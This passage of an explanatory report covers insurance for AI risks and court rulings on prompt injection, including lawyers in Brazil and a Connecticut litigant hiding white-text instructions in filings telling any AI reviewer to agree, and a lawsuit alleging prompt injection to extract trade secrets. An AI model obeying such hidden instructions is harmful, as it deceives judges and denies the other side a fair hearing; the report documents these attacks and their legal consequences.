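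Other insurers are selling cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 some Lloyd's of London insurers began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers losses caused by an AI tool's mistakes. Coalition, a cyber insurer, changed its policy wording in 2024 so that a security failure caused by AI counts as an insured event.

Exclusions may be rational because insurers rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time, and thousands of businesses may use the same vendor's AI agent. An attack that worked on one business could work on many within days, as the Drift theft did through a single supplier. An insurer that covered all of them would face hundreds of claims at once.

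### Court decisions on prompt injection

In the known cases where courts have punished people for prompt injection, the target was the court itself. On 12 May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for hiding instructions in a filing. According to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the lawyers knew that Brazilian courts used AI to review filings.

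On 6 August, Connecticut judge Walter Spader ruled on a similar trick in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, had filed motions containing white text that instructed any AI reading them to agree. Spader noticed odd white spaces while reading the motions on paper. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side could neither see nor answer, and ordered Elliott to file in person on paper from then on. Bush and Gray believe this was the first such decision in the United States.

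The same reasoning could apply to a dishonest job applicant or insurance claimant, because hiding the text was good evidence of intent. The penalties depended on a court's power over the people who appear before it, so they would not be available to an employer or insurer, who would need to prove fraud or breach of contract instead.

Companies have also begun to sue each other. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in June 2025, the plaintiff alleges that a competitor used prompt injection to extract trade secrets from its AI. Bush and Gray think a court would probably consider this an improper way to obtain a secret, but no court has settled the question.

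A web search in late 2026 found no ruling on whether a deployer or vendor must compensate someone harmed by a prompt injection. Such disputes might never lead to a ruling, because many consumer contracts require private arbitration and a company with an embarrassing security failure has good reason to settle.
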